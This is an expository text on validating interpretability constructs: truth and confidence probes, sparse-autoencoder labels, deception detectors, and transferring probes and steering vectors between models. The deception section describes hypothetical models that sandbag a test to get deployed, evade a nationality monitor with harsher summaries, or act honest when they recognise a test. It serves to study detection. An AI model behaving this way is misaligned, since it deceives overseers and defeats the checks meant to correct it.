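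Suppose a researcher wants to know whether truthfulness and confidence are two separate constructs in a language model. By confidence she means how sure the model is of its verdict on a statement, whether the verdict is "true" or "false". She trains a probe for each construct, which gives her two scores for every statement, and she gets two more from steering. For truthfulness, she records how hard she has to push along a truth direction before the model changes its verdict, counting the push as positive if the model began with "true" and negative if it began with "false". For confidence, she records how hard she has to push along a confidence direction before the model starts to hedge. Here are three patterns of correlation she might find, with invented numbers.

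| Scores compared | Two constructs | One construct, two names | Scores that reflect the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness probe and truthfulness steering | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Confidence probe and confidence steering | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Truthfulness probe and confidence probe | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Truthfulness steering and confidence steering | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness probe and confidence steering | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
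| Confidence probe and truthfulness steering | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

The "two constructs" column would support her use of two names, because the two truthfulness scores agree with each other much better than with either confidence score. In the next column, every pair agrees about equally well, so the data don't justify a second name. If she had compared only the two truthfulness scores, she would have found 0.70 in both cases and couldn't have told them apart. In the last column, the two probes agree with each other but not with steering. They may both be responding to something irrelevant, such as the length of the statement.

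A correlation of 0.7 is compatible with either a single construct or two overlapping ones, because measurement error can account for the whole difference from 1. If all four scores measure a single construct, and each correlates with it at 0.84, any two scores will correlate at $0.84 \times 0.84 \approx 0.7$.

Her choice of statements also affects the result. If the true ones are about famous cities and the false ones about obscure cities, the model will be surer of the true ones, and the two constructs will look like one. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem with honesty and formality, which no one can tell apart when the honest texts are also the formal ones. They recommend that a feature's label come with the set of contrasts that supports it. Here the researcher also needs true statements about obscure cities and false ones about famous cities. She should also compute her steering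 directions from different statements than the ones she used for her probes. If she steers with the probe's own weights, the two methods are no longer independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence.

Steering allows a further test that questionnaires don't. A researcher can push the model along the truth direction and read the truthfulness and confidence probes at a later layer. If truthfulness and confidence are separate constructs, the truthfulness reading should change and the confidence reading should hardly change. Hu and colleagues similarly advise researchers to predict which quantities an intervention should leave alone.

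### Coffee, coffins and other labels

The labels that language models write for sparse-autoencoder latents need the same kind of evidence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested such labels for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff" in both "coffee shop" and "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this latent in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labelled as being about Morocco was active on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

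The label "references to coffee" could pass an ordinary test of how well it predicts the latent's activity. Suppose that, of every 100 passages that activate the latent, 97 are about coffee and 3 are about funerals. The label will then be right about 97 per cent of the active passages and nearly all the inactive ones, but a tester who collects passages containing "coffin" will find it wrong about every one.

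Labels can also fail to distinguish one latent from another. The same study found five latents with coffee-related labels in a single layer. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for "references to cafés and coffee culture", and measured how strongly all five latents responded. Only two of the five sets of terms drew the strongest response from the latent whose label they matched. On the terms for coffee's "cultural significance", the latent with that label scored 1.09, while the one for "mentions of coffee and related terms" scored 4.16. Someone who chose a latent by its label could easily have chosen the wrong one, although some overlap is natural because a general coffee latent should respond to most coffee words.

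The researchers picked examples to illustrate problems and worked with one family of sparse autoencoders, so they did not measure how often labels are wrong. Some labels held up well, including one for expressions of regret and sadness. A latent with a bad label can still be meaningful. For example, "words containing coff" seems to describe the coffee latent quite accurately.

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose tests for a latent's label. Support for the label is weak if it rests on selected passages, and moderate if the label predicts the latent's activity on new passages, both positive and negative. Support is stronger if the label also holds after testing on hard negatives, which resemble the positive passages but should leave the latent inactive, and after deliberate searches for counterexamples. The label should also fit this latent better than it fits similar latents.

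The right tests for a label depend on what it describes. A latent labelled "past tense" should stay active when someone replaces "walked" with "sang", but a latent labelled "the word walked" should not. A label that describes what activates a latent needs different tests from one that describes how the latent affects the output. Random-network baselines have shown that a good score for predicting activity does not prove that the network learned what the label describes.

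### Labelling deception

Researchers can test the coffee label on passages about coffee and passages about coffins, because any reader can tell them apart. A deception detector is much harder to test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss strategic deception, in which a system tries to bring about some outcome by causing a false belief in someone. They argue that researchers lack the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector for it, because the label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do.

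This makes testing the detector circular. Researchers need transcripts already labelled as deceptive or honest, and to label them they need to know the model's beliefs and aims. They have to infer these from its behaviour, which often fits several explanations, or from its activations, which they can interpret only with an instrument much like the one they are testing. Smith and colleagues add that for current models there may not always be a definite answer.

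The following cases show how little a transcript settles.

| What happens | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe otherwise? | Is it trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes an honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Someone has trained it to give wrong answers to users called Alice | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not |
| It plays a lying character because the prompt asks for one | Yes | Perhaps | Unclear |
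| It fails a test on purpose so that a company will deploy it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It chooses true words that will mislead the listener | No | No | Yes |

A reader who can check the facts can fill in the falsehood column from the transcript. The other two columns, the ones that matter for strategic deception, need further evidence.

Smith and colleagues compare the Alice model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may understand that whining gives its owner a false belief, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. In another of their examples, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have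 planned this, or training might have given it a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities.

Bad labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose 100 transcripts are labelled "deceptive", but in 40 of them the model was only playing a role. One detector responds only to strategic deception, so it flags 60. Another responds to villainous language, which all 100 contain, so it flags every one. The second detector scores higher, but it would miss a model that deliberately failed a test without using villainous language.

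Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds. One is to ignore the model's aims and detect only lies, meaning statements that the model itself believes to be false. Researchers would still need to know what the model believes, and a prompt can sometimes seem to change its beliefs. A statement that contradicts the model's usual answer may then be honest in that context. A lie detector would also miss deception that uses only true statements.

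Researchers could also take the labels from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues considered this sound for the models of the time, but doubted that it would remain a complete solution. A later model might not write down the aims that matter.

Researchers could also train a model to deceive, so that they know in advance what it will do. They would then know what behaviour they had rewarded, but not whether the model had acquired an aim or, like the Alice model, only a response to a cue. They could avoid artificial set-ups by looking for deception that arises in ordinary use, but somebody would still have to decide which cases are deceptive.

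Finally, researchers could train a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic ones. This kind of generalization has often worked in machine learning, but to check whether it works here, researchers would need the labelled strategic cases that they lack. Smith and colleagues think all these approaches are worth pursuing but that none is likely to be enough alone.

The circularity is less of a problem if researchers accept labels that are only probably right. They can improve a label by changing what the listener knows and watching how the model responds. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the dog has probably only learned a habit. Likewise, researchers could tell the loan model that the monitor will compare every summary with the original application. A model trying to fool the monitor would then have a reason to change its summaries,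 while a model with a fixed habit would not. Researchers don't need a detector for this test because they predict the behaviour from the definition of strategic deception, but the model has to believe what they tell it.

People used thermometers in a similar way to correct judgements of temperature made by touch. But heat doesn't react to attempts to measure it, whereas a model that deceives strategically may recognise the test and behave as an honest model would. Repeated testing is therefore least reliable for the models that are most important for a deception detector to catch.

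Many practical problems don't require a label of this kind. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, and train it to do so less, without deciding whether it intends to deceive them. A team with a detector can also make a smaller, defensible claim, such as that the detector flagged 95 of 100 transcripts in which a model followed an instruction to mislead someone. The team can establish this association between a score and a kind of transcript without knowing what the model believed.

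## Whether a construct keeps its meaning in new contexts and new models

A team whose deception detector has flagged 95 of 100 transcripts will soon want to use it on other transcripts, and probably on another model. Opening the company's chatbot to a new group of customers changes the inputs but not the network. Training the model further changes the weights, although the new network is still derived from the old one. Switching to a competitor's model means using a network that shares no weights with the old one. Its activations may not even have the same number of entries, so the old direction can't be applied without some kind of translation. Joshi and colleagues borrow the word "transportability" from causal inference for the question of when a conclusion carries over from one setting to another.

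### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to two groups of people. A questionnaire about depression may ask how often someone cries. If men cry less often than women who are equally depressed, a man and a woman who give the same answer probably differ in how depressed they are. A measure is invariant between two groups if it relates to its construct in the same way in both. The usual model of a person's answer $x$ to one question is

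$$x = \nu + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's level of depression. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises with each unit of depression, the intercept $\nu$ is the expected answer at level zero, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the answer. Psychologists fit the model to each group and check first whether the same questions reflect the construct in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the intercepts are equal. The question about crying could have the same loading for men and women but a lower intercept for men.

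The same equation works for activations. Let $c$ be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and write the activation as $h = \nu + \lambda c + \varepsilon$. Now $\nu$ is the average activation over false statements, and $\lambda$ is the difference of means. A probe with weights $w$ gives the score

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \nu + (w \cdot \lambda)\,c + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

| Psychologists' condition | Question about a direction in a new setting | What a researcher can keep if the answer is yes |
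|---|---|---|
| Same structure | Does any direction still separate cases with the property from cases without it? | The construct, with a new probe |
| Same loadings | Does the old direction still separate them, and the same way round? | The old probe's ranking of cases |
| Same intercepts | Do comparable cases still get about the same scores? | The old threshold |

The match is loose because psychologists cannot observe $\eta$ and must infer the loadings from correlations among many questions, while a researcher with labelled statements can calculate $\nu$ and $\lambda$ directly. This helps her only as far as she can trust the labels, and labels for deception are the hardest to trust.

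In the three-number network, the direction $u = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$ gave true statements an average score of 1.6 and false ones −3.4, with a threshold at −0.9. Suppose the statements are now in legal language, which adds $(-1, 0, 3)$ to every activation. The average activation moves from $(4, 2, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 4)$ for true statements and from $(1, 2, 5)$ to $(0, 2, 8)$ for false ones. The difference between the averages is still $(3, 0, -4)$, so the loading is the same, but every score falls by 3.

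| Statement | Score in plain language | Score in legal language |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| True | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| True | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| False | −2.4 | −5.4 |
| False | −3.4 | −6.4 |
| False | −4.4 | −7.4 |

With the old threshold, the probe classifies all six plain statements correctly but classifies two of the true legal ones as false. It still scores every true legal statement above every false one. Researchers often measure a ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The AUC is 1 in both columns, so a researcher who looked only at the AUC would miss these errors.

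She could fix the threshold by lowering it to −3.9. If half the statements are true in both settings, she can find this value without labels, because the average score over all statements falls from −0.9 to −3.9. But if 90 per cent of the legal statements are true, their average score is −1.9, and a threshold there would misclassify the true statement at −2.4. She therefore needs to know what share of the statements are true to recalibrate without labels.

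### New inputs to the same model

Some truth probes fail in ways that changing the threshold cannot fix. The probe that reversed between "larger than" and "smaller than" had a loading of the wrong sign, meaning that it tended to score false statements above true ones. A researcher can flip the sign of such a probe, but needs labelled examples to know that it is reversed. Flipping the sign would help little with the probes that fell to about chance on Herrmann and Levinstein's negated sentences. Vectors for traits such as assertiveness also change with the character that a model is playing.

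More often, the ranking gets worse and the threshold also moves. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest to detect harmful requests. XSTest's safe prompts contain the same alarming words as its unsafe ones; one asks how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then used the probes to score prompts from OR-Bench, 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

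| Model | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic OR-Bench prompts above a threshold that catches 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 34% |

The AUC changed, so more than the intercept must have moved. The probes seem to respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. At their default threshold, they flagged at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sound harmful. On the new data, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B did hardly better than a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts, which reached 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on OR-Bench. OR-Bench's labels come from automatic moderation, so labelling errors may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the name "harmful request" overstates what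 these probes detect.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes made from interpretable parts generally coped less well with changed test examples than ordinary logistic regression on the full activations. The researchers used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task they picked the sparse-autoencoder latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those latents alone. For eight of the tasks they also changed the test examples, for instance by translating the text into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

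The failure on changed text has two likely causes. The chosen latents might have been irrelevant to the task, or they might have been relevant but not responded to the new kind of text. One task was to say whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and one of the eight latents chosen for it was described as responding to materials for scientific experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the latents by relevance and kept only the best, the AUC on the changed sentences rose by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. A third task, identifying politicians, seemed to need all eight latents. So irrelevant latents explain at most part of the failure. A relevant latent could also fail if, for example, it responds to living rooms only in English, because its label could be accurate on English text while the latent is useless for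 French.

Steering vectors can work on new inputs even when probes do poorly. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. To get the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning, they made vectors from the difference between reasoning that mentioned it and reasoning that did not. In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on the MMLU question set, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. A vector made from one cue or question set worked about as well on another cue or set as the vector made for that one. On MMLU, the share of cue-following answers that did not mention the cue fell from 31 to 5 per cent, while the model followed the cue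 about as often as before.

Whether steering worked depended on the model and the questions. It did almost nothing in Gemma-3 4B. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors made from MMLU and BBH didn't help on those questions but did help on GPQA, so testing them only on the datasets they came from would have missed this benefit. Probes for whether a model mentions the cue performed modestly on GPQA, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.70, and these scores did not predict how well steering worked.

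### The same model after further training

Tsatsos also applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of the model it came from: the developer's chat version and a distilled version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

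A rotation of 30 degrees sounds like a lot, but a probe only registers movement along its own weights. Let further training change the difference of means in the three-number network from $(3, 0, -4)$ to $(3, 3, -4)$. The new vector is 31 degrees away from the old one. The gap that the old probe sees is

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0 \times 3 - 0.8 \times (-4) = 5,$$

exactly as before, because all the change is at right angles to the probe. Something similar may have happened in the distilled models. If the rotation had reduced the separation in the simplest way, a probe would have kept a share equal to the cosine of the angle, or about 82 to 86 per cent. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation says little about harmfulness in particular.

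The threshold held up less well. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in the distilled models, compared with 29 to 42 per cent in the originals. The ranking had hardly changed, so the scores must have shifted, as in the legal-language example. Tsatsos tested four base models and one distillation method, using labels for the prompts but not for the models' behaviour. Tsatsos calls the AUCs similar but does not claim that they are equal.

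Researchers usually judge whether a sparse autoencoder still works after its model is trained further by how well it reconstructs the model's activations. Tsatsos describes a test in which Kissane and colleagues used autoencoders trained on base models to reconstruct the activations of chat models. For Mistral-7B, the base autoencoder preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat model. For an early Gemma model, the base autoencoder reconstructed activations poorly. Galichin and colleagues later found that reconstruction was 7 to 8 per cent worse across several newer pairs of models, and that latents stayed relevant but were active in different patterns. An autoencoder can also remain useful after some of its model's weights are removed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that removing half the weights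 of Gemma 3 1B raised the unexplained share of the variance from 0.011 to 0.024 with one pruning method and to 0.077 with another.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are still useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error than those for base models, but they were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

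Some researchers use a fixed autoencoder to find out what further training has changed in a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, keeps the autoencoders frozen, and treats any change in their latents as a genuine change in the model's representations. Freezing the autoencoders rules out the possibility that they have adapted. But if a latent for politeness becomes more active after fine-tuning, the model may be representing more politeness, or its activations may have shifted so that the same politeness gets a higher reading. Researchers have to rule out the second possibility before comparing the latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning, just as psychologists do before comparing two groups' average scores on the same questionnaire.

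### Translating a direction into another model

Two models from different developers have no shared coordinates, so researchers have to estimate how one model's activations correspond to the other's. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this for 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model could be the source of a direction or the target that receives it, which gives $11 \times 10 = 110$ ordered pairs. They treated each pair in the same way:

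1. They ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and recorded the activations.
2. They fitted a linear map that predicts the target's activation from the source's.
3. They computed a direction in the source from labelled examples.
4. They put the direction through the map and used the result in the target.

One of these directions was for refusal, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They added it to the target's activations while the target answered harmless requests, and counted how often it now refused. Mistral-7B refused too few harmful requests to serve as a target here, which left 100 pairs. They compared each carried direction with the one computed in the target itself:

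$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0},$$

where $E$ is the refusal rate with the direction in question and $E_0$ is the rate without steering. If the target's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80 per cent and the carried one raises them from 0 to 43 per cent, then $R$ is 54 per cent.

The average was the same when they fitted the map on 5,400 ordinary questions. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, $R$ rose to 102 per cent, so the transferred directions worked as well as the targets' own. A map fitted only on arithmetic word problems gave 2 per cent. Random directions, and random source directions put through the general map, gave at most 1 per cent.

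They tried the same with a direction that ranks candidate answers by correctness and with a probe for positive and negative reviews.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal: share of own effect | Correct answers on TruthfulQA: share of own gain | Sentiment probe: accuracy (own probe 89.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the relevant kind | 102% | 98% | 89.6% |
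| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | 15% | 57.5% |

Model size and family mattered surprisingly little. With the relevant prompts included, a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter one with 101 per cent of the effect of the larger model's own direction, and the reverse transfer reached 96 per cent. A small sample of prompts can still give a poor direction by chance, and the weakest set of 32 recovered only 44 per cent of the effect.

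### The coverage score

The arithmetic map fails because arithmetic problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so the map gets no evidence about what a difference in harmfulness looks like in the target. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. Let $X$ hold the source's activations on the prompts used for the map, one row per prompt, with the mean subtracted. Let $\delta$ be the source's direction, and let $k$ be a penalty that keeps the map's weights small. Then

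$$c = \frac{\|\delta S\|}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + kI)^{-1} X^\top X.$$

The matrix $S$ shrinks the direction most along axes where the prompts vary least. It keeps the fraction $s/(s+k)$ of the component along an axis where the prompts' total squared variation is $s$.

For example, with $k = 1$ and a direction $\delta = (0.6, 0.8)$, prompts with variation 99 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second give fractions of 0.99 and 0.2. The direction shrinks to $(0.594, 0.16)$, and its coverage is 0.62. If a few more prompts raise the variation along the second axis to 19, the second fraction becomes 0.95 and the coverage rises to 0.96.

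For refusal, the map built from ordinary questions had a coverage of 0.88, and adding the relevant prompts raised it to 0.995. On average, runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent of the target's own effect, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. The prompts have to resemble the text on which the direction operates, not just share its topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a set of science questions, but the map recovered only 16 per cent of the gain on ARC because the correctness direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer. Adding candidate answers raised the recovery to 88 per cent.

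Armstrong and colleagues also prove that if the two models' activations correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, then, leaving random noise aside, the angle $\theta$ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}.$$

The number $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. When $\kappa$ is 1, a coverage of 0.995 keeps the angle below 6 degrees, and a coverage of 0.88 keeps it below 29 degrees. When $\kappa$ is 2, the limit for a coverage of 0.88 rises to 72 degrees, which is a weak guarantee.

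The formula for $c$ does not depend on the target model, so a model that had never learned to refuse anything would get the same score as one that refuses constantly. Coverage also did not predict which pairs of models would do best with a given map. If a transfer fails despite a high score, the choice of prompts is probably not the cause, but a high score does not show whether the target has the construct.

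### Probes and pushes need different translations

Transferring a probe from one model to another requires a different calculation from transferring a push. If the first number in model B is always twice the first number in model A, and their second numbers are equal, then a push of $(1, 1)$ in A corresponds to a push of $(2, 1)$ in B. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ in A adds A's two numbers. Getting the same total from B's numbers requires halving the first, so the probe's weights in B are $(0.5, 1)$. The push and the probe, which had the same vector in A, are 37 degrees apart in B.

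Sadeghi and Becker translated steering vectors and probes between three models, using the right method for each. To go from model A to model B, they multiplied a steering vector by the map from A to B, and a probe by the transpose of the map from B to A. A translated probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. A translated difference of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

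Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance, so the difference is only a tendency. Some of it may come from the scale. The target's own probes were close to the maximum AUC, where a large loss of separation barely changes the score. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, still more than steering kept in nine comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker also fitted their maps on neutral sentences, and these maps predicted activations less well for the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal direction lost nearly half its effect with a map of this sort, but none when the map was fitted with relevant prompts included. Much of the loss in steering could therefore come from the maps, though nobody has repeated the comparison with better ones.

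### Two contrary findings

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. The models then often put code in replies to questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own direction for this habit reduced the number of such replies by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the models, random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect. Directions transferred from another model reduced the number by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 pairs, but in all six, random directions or directions at right angles to the transferred one worked about as well.

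These results conflict with the ones on refusal less directly than they seem to, because almost any large disturbance might break an odd habit, whereas making a model politely refuse a harmless request takes something more specific. The carried vectors and their matched controls may also have been larger than the models' own vectors, since random directions the size of the models' own vectors had little effect. Syed fitted each map on the same 115 prompts, a small sample for spaces with over a thousand dimensions. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust any transfer that researchers report without random controls.

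Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. On those models, the probes were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers. On a measure of overall similarity between activations, which runs from 0 to 1, trained models scored 0.61 and untrained models with random weights scored 0.86. Overall similarity between two models' activations is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same constructs.

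The two groups use "correctness" to mean different things. Armstrong and colleagues' direction ranks candidate answers, and which answer is right doesn't depend on the model. Usama and Chang's probe predicts whether the model being probed will succeed. Two models can fail on different problems, so a probe trained to predict one model's failures may mispredict the other's, even if both represent the problems in the same way. Sadeghi and Becker found only moderate agreement between their models on which questions they could not answer.

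### What a successful transfer proves

When a direction carried over from the source model makes the target model refuse as often as the target's own direction does, it plays the same role in the target. The match is unlikely to be an accident, because the map between the models was fitted without any information about refusals, and random source directions had no effect when mapped the same way. It is harder to tell whether the two models have the same thing or two different things that do the same job.

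Biologists make a similar distinction between homologous and analogous structures. A human arm and a bat's wing are homologous because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor. The wings of bats and insects are analogous because they evolved separately but do the same work. A direction in a chat model is homologous to the base-model direction it developed from, even if training has rotated it by 30 degrees. Directions in Llama and Qwen can only be analogous, although the two models learned from overlapping text. In an experiment Tsatsos cites on models with deliberately hidden harmful behaviour, directions for detecting that behaviour carried over between models with different hidden goals that came from the same base model, but not between different base models.

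For many purposes an analogous structure is enough. Someone who wants to predict refusals in Qwen needs a direction that predicts them, wherever it came from. But different vectors can fill the same role. In the experiments on cues, the vector made from BBH steered about as well as the others, though it didn't point in a similar direction.

Transfer also can't show that the construct has the right name. If a "truth" direction in Llama actually tracks common belief, a good map between the models will take it to the direction for common belief in Qwen, which will work just as well on uncontroversial statements. Models trained on similar text are likely to share such confounds.

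The method may also be circular, because choosing those 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts requires a concept of harm. Armstrong and colleagues concede this for refusal. When both directions came from the same 32 prompts, the one computed in the target model recovered 97 per cent of the full effect and the one carried over recovered 103 per cent, so carrying it over saved no labelling. The transfer's success is evidence that the two models correspond, but it revealed nothing that wasn't already in the prompts.

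The other tools are less circular. To carry the sentiment probe, the researchers added reviews to the map without sorting them into positive and negative. They also tried to build a probe from the target's activations on these reviews. They took the direction along which the activations varied most and let someone who knew the answer decide which end was positive. The carried probe was about as accurate as the target's own, but the probe built from unsorted reviews was 22 points less accurate. The information about which reviews are positive must therefore have come from the source model. The researchers still needed some idea of where sentiment matters to choose reviews, but they didn't need to know which texts have it.

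### An order for revalidating a construct

The order of the checks matters, because adjusting a threshold won't fix a probe that ranks cases badly, and a failure caused by a poor map isn't evidence against the construct.

1. Decide what the construct has to do in the new setting. A probe that ranks requests well may be all that a human reviewer needs, while an automatic filter also needs a threshold. After distillation, Tsatsos's probes ranked prompts about as well as before but raised more false alarms.

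2. Test the old probe or vector on unfamiliar data in the old model. The researchers behind *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checked that their truth probes generalised within the original model before applying them to fine-tuned versions.

3. Find out whether the new setting has the property at all. Train a new probe there, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, since the words alone did nearly as well as one of the probes on OR-Bench. For behaviour, check that the model shows it, as Armstrong and colleagues did when they excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal.

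4. If the model is a different one, fit the map on prompts that include the kind of text on which the construct operates, and calculate the coverage. If the score is low, add prompts before drawing any conclusion about the construct.

5. Apply the old or carried probe and compare its ranking with that of the new probe. The angle between the old and new directions is no substitute, since rotations of up to 35 degrees did almost no harm. For a sparse autoencoder, test the labels of the latents on new passages as well, because a low reconstruction error did not make latents useful for detecting machine-written text.

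6. Reset the threshold with labelled cases from the new setting. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe prompts in one collection caught as few as 19 per cent in another.

7. Before steering, compare the vector with random vectors of the same size in the new setting. Syed's carried directions looked effective until the random ones did about as well.

8. Test the name again on cases that separate it from its nearest rivals, such as benign requests that sound dangerous, or misconceptions that many people believe. A probe can pass every earlier check in a new model and still have the wrong name, if it had the wrong name in the old one.
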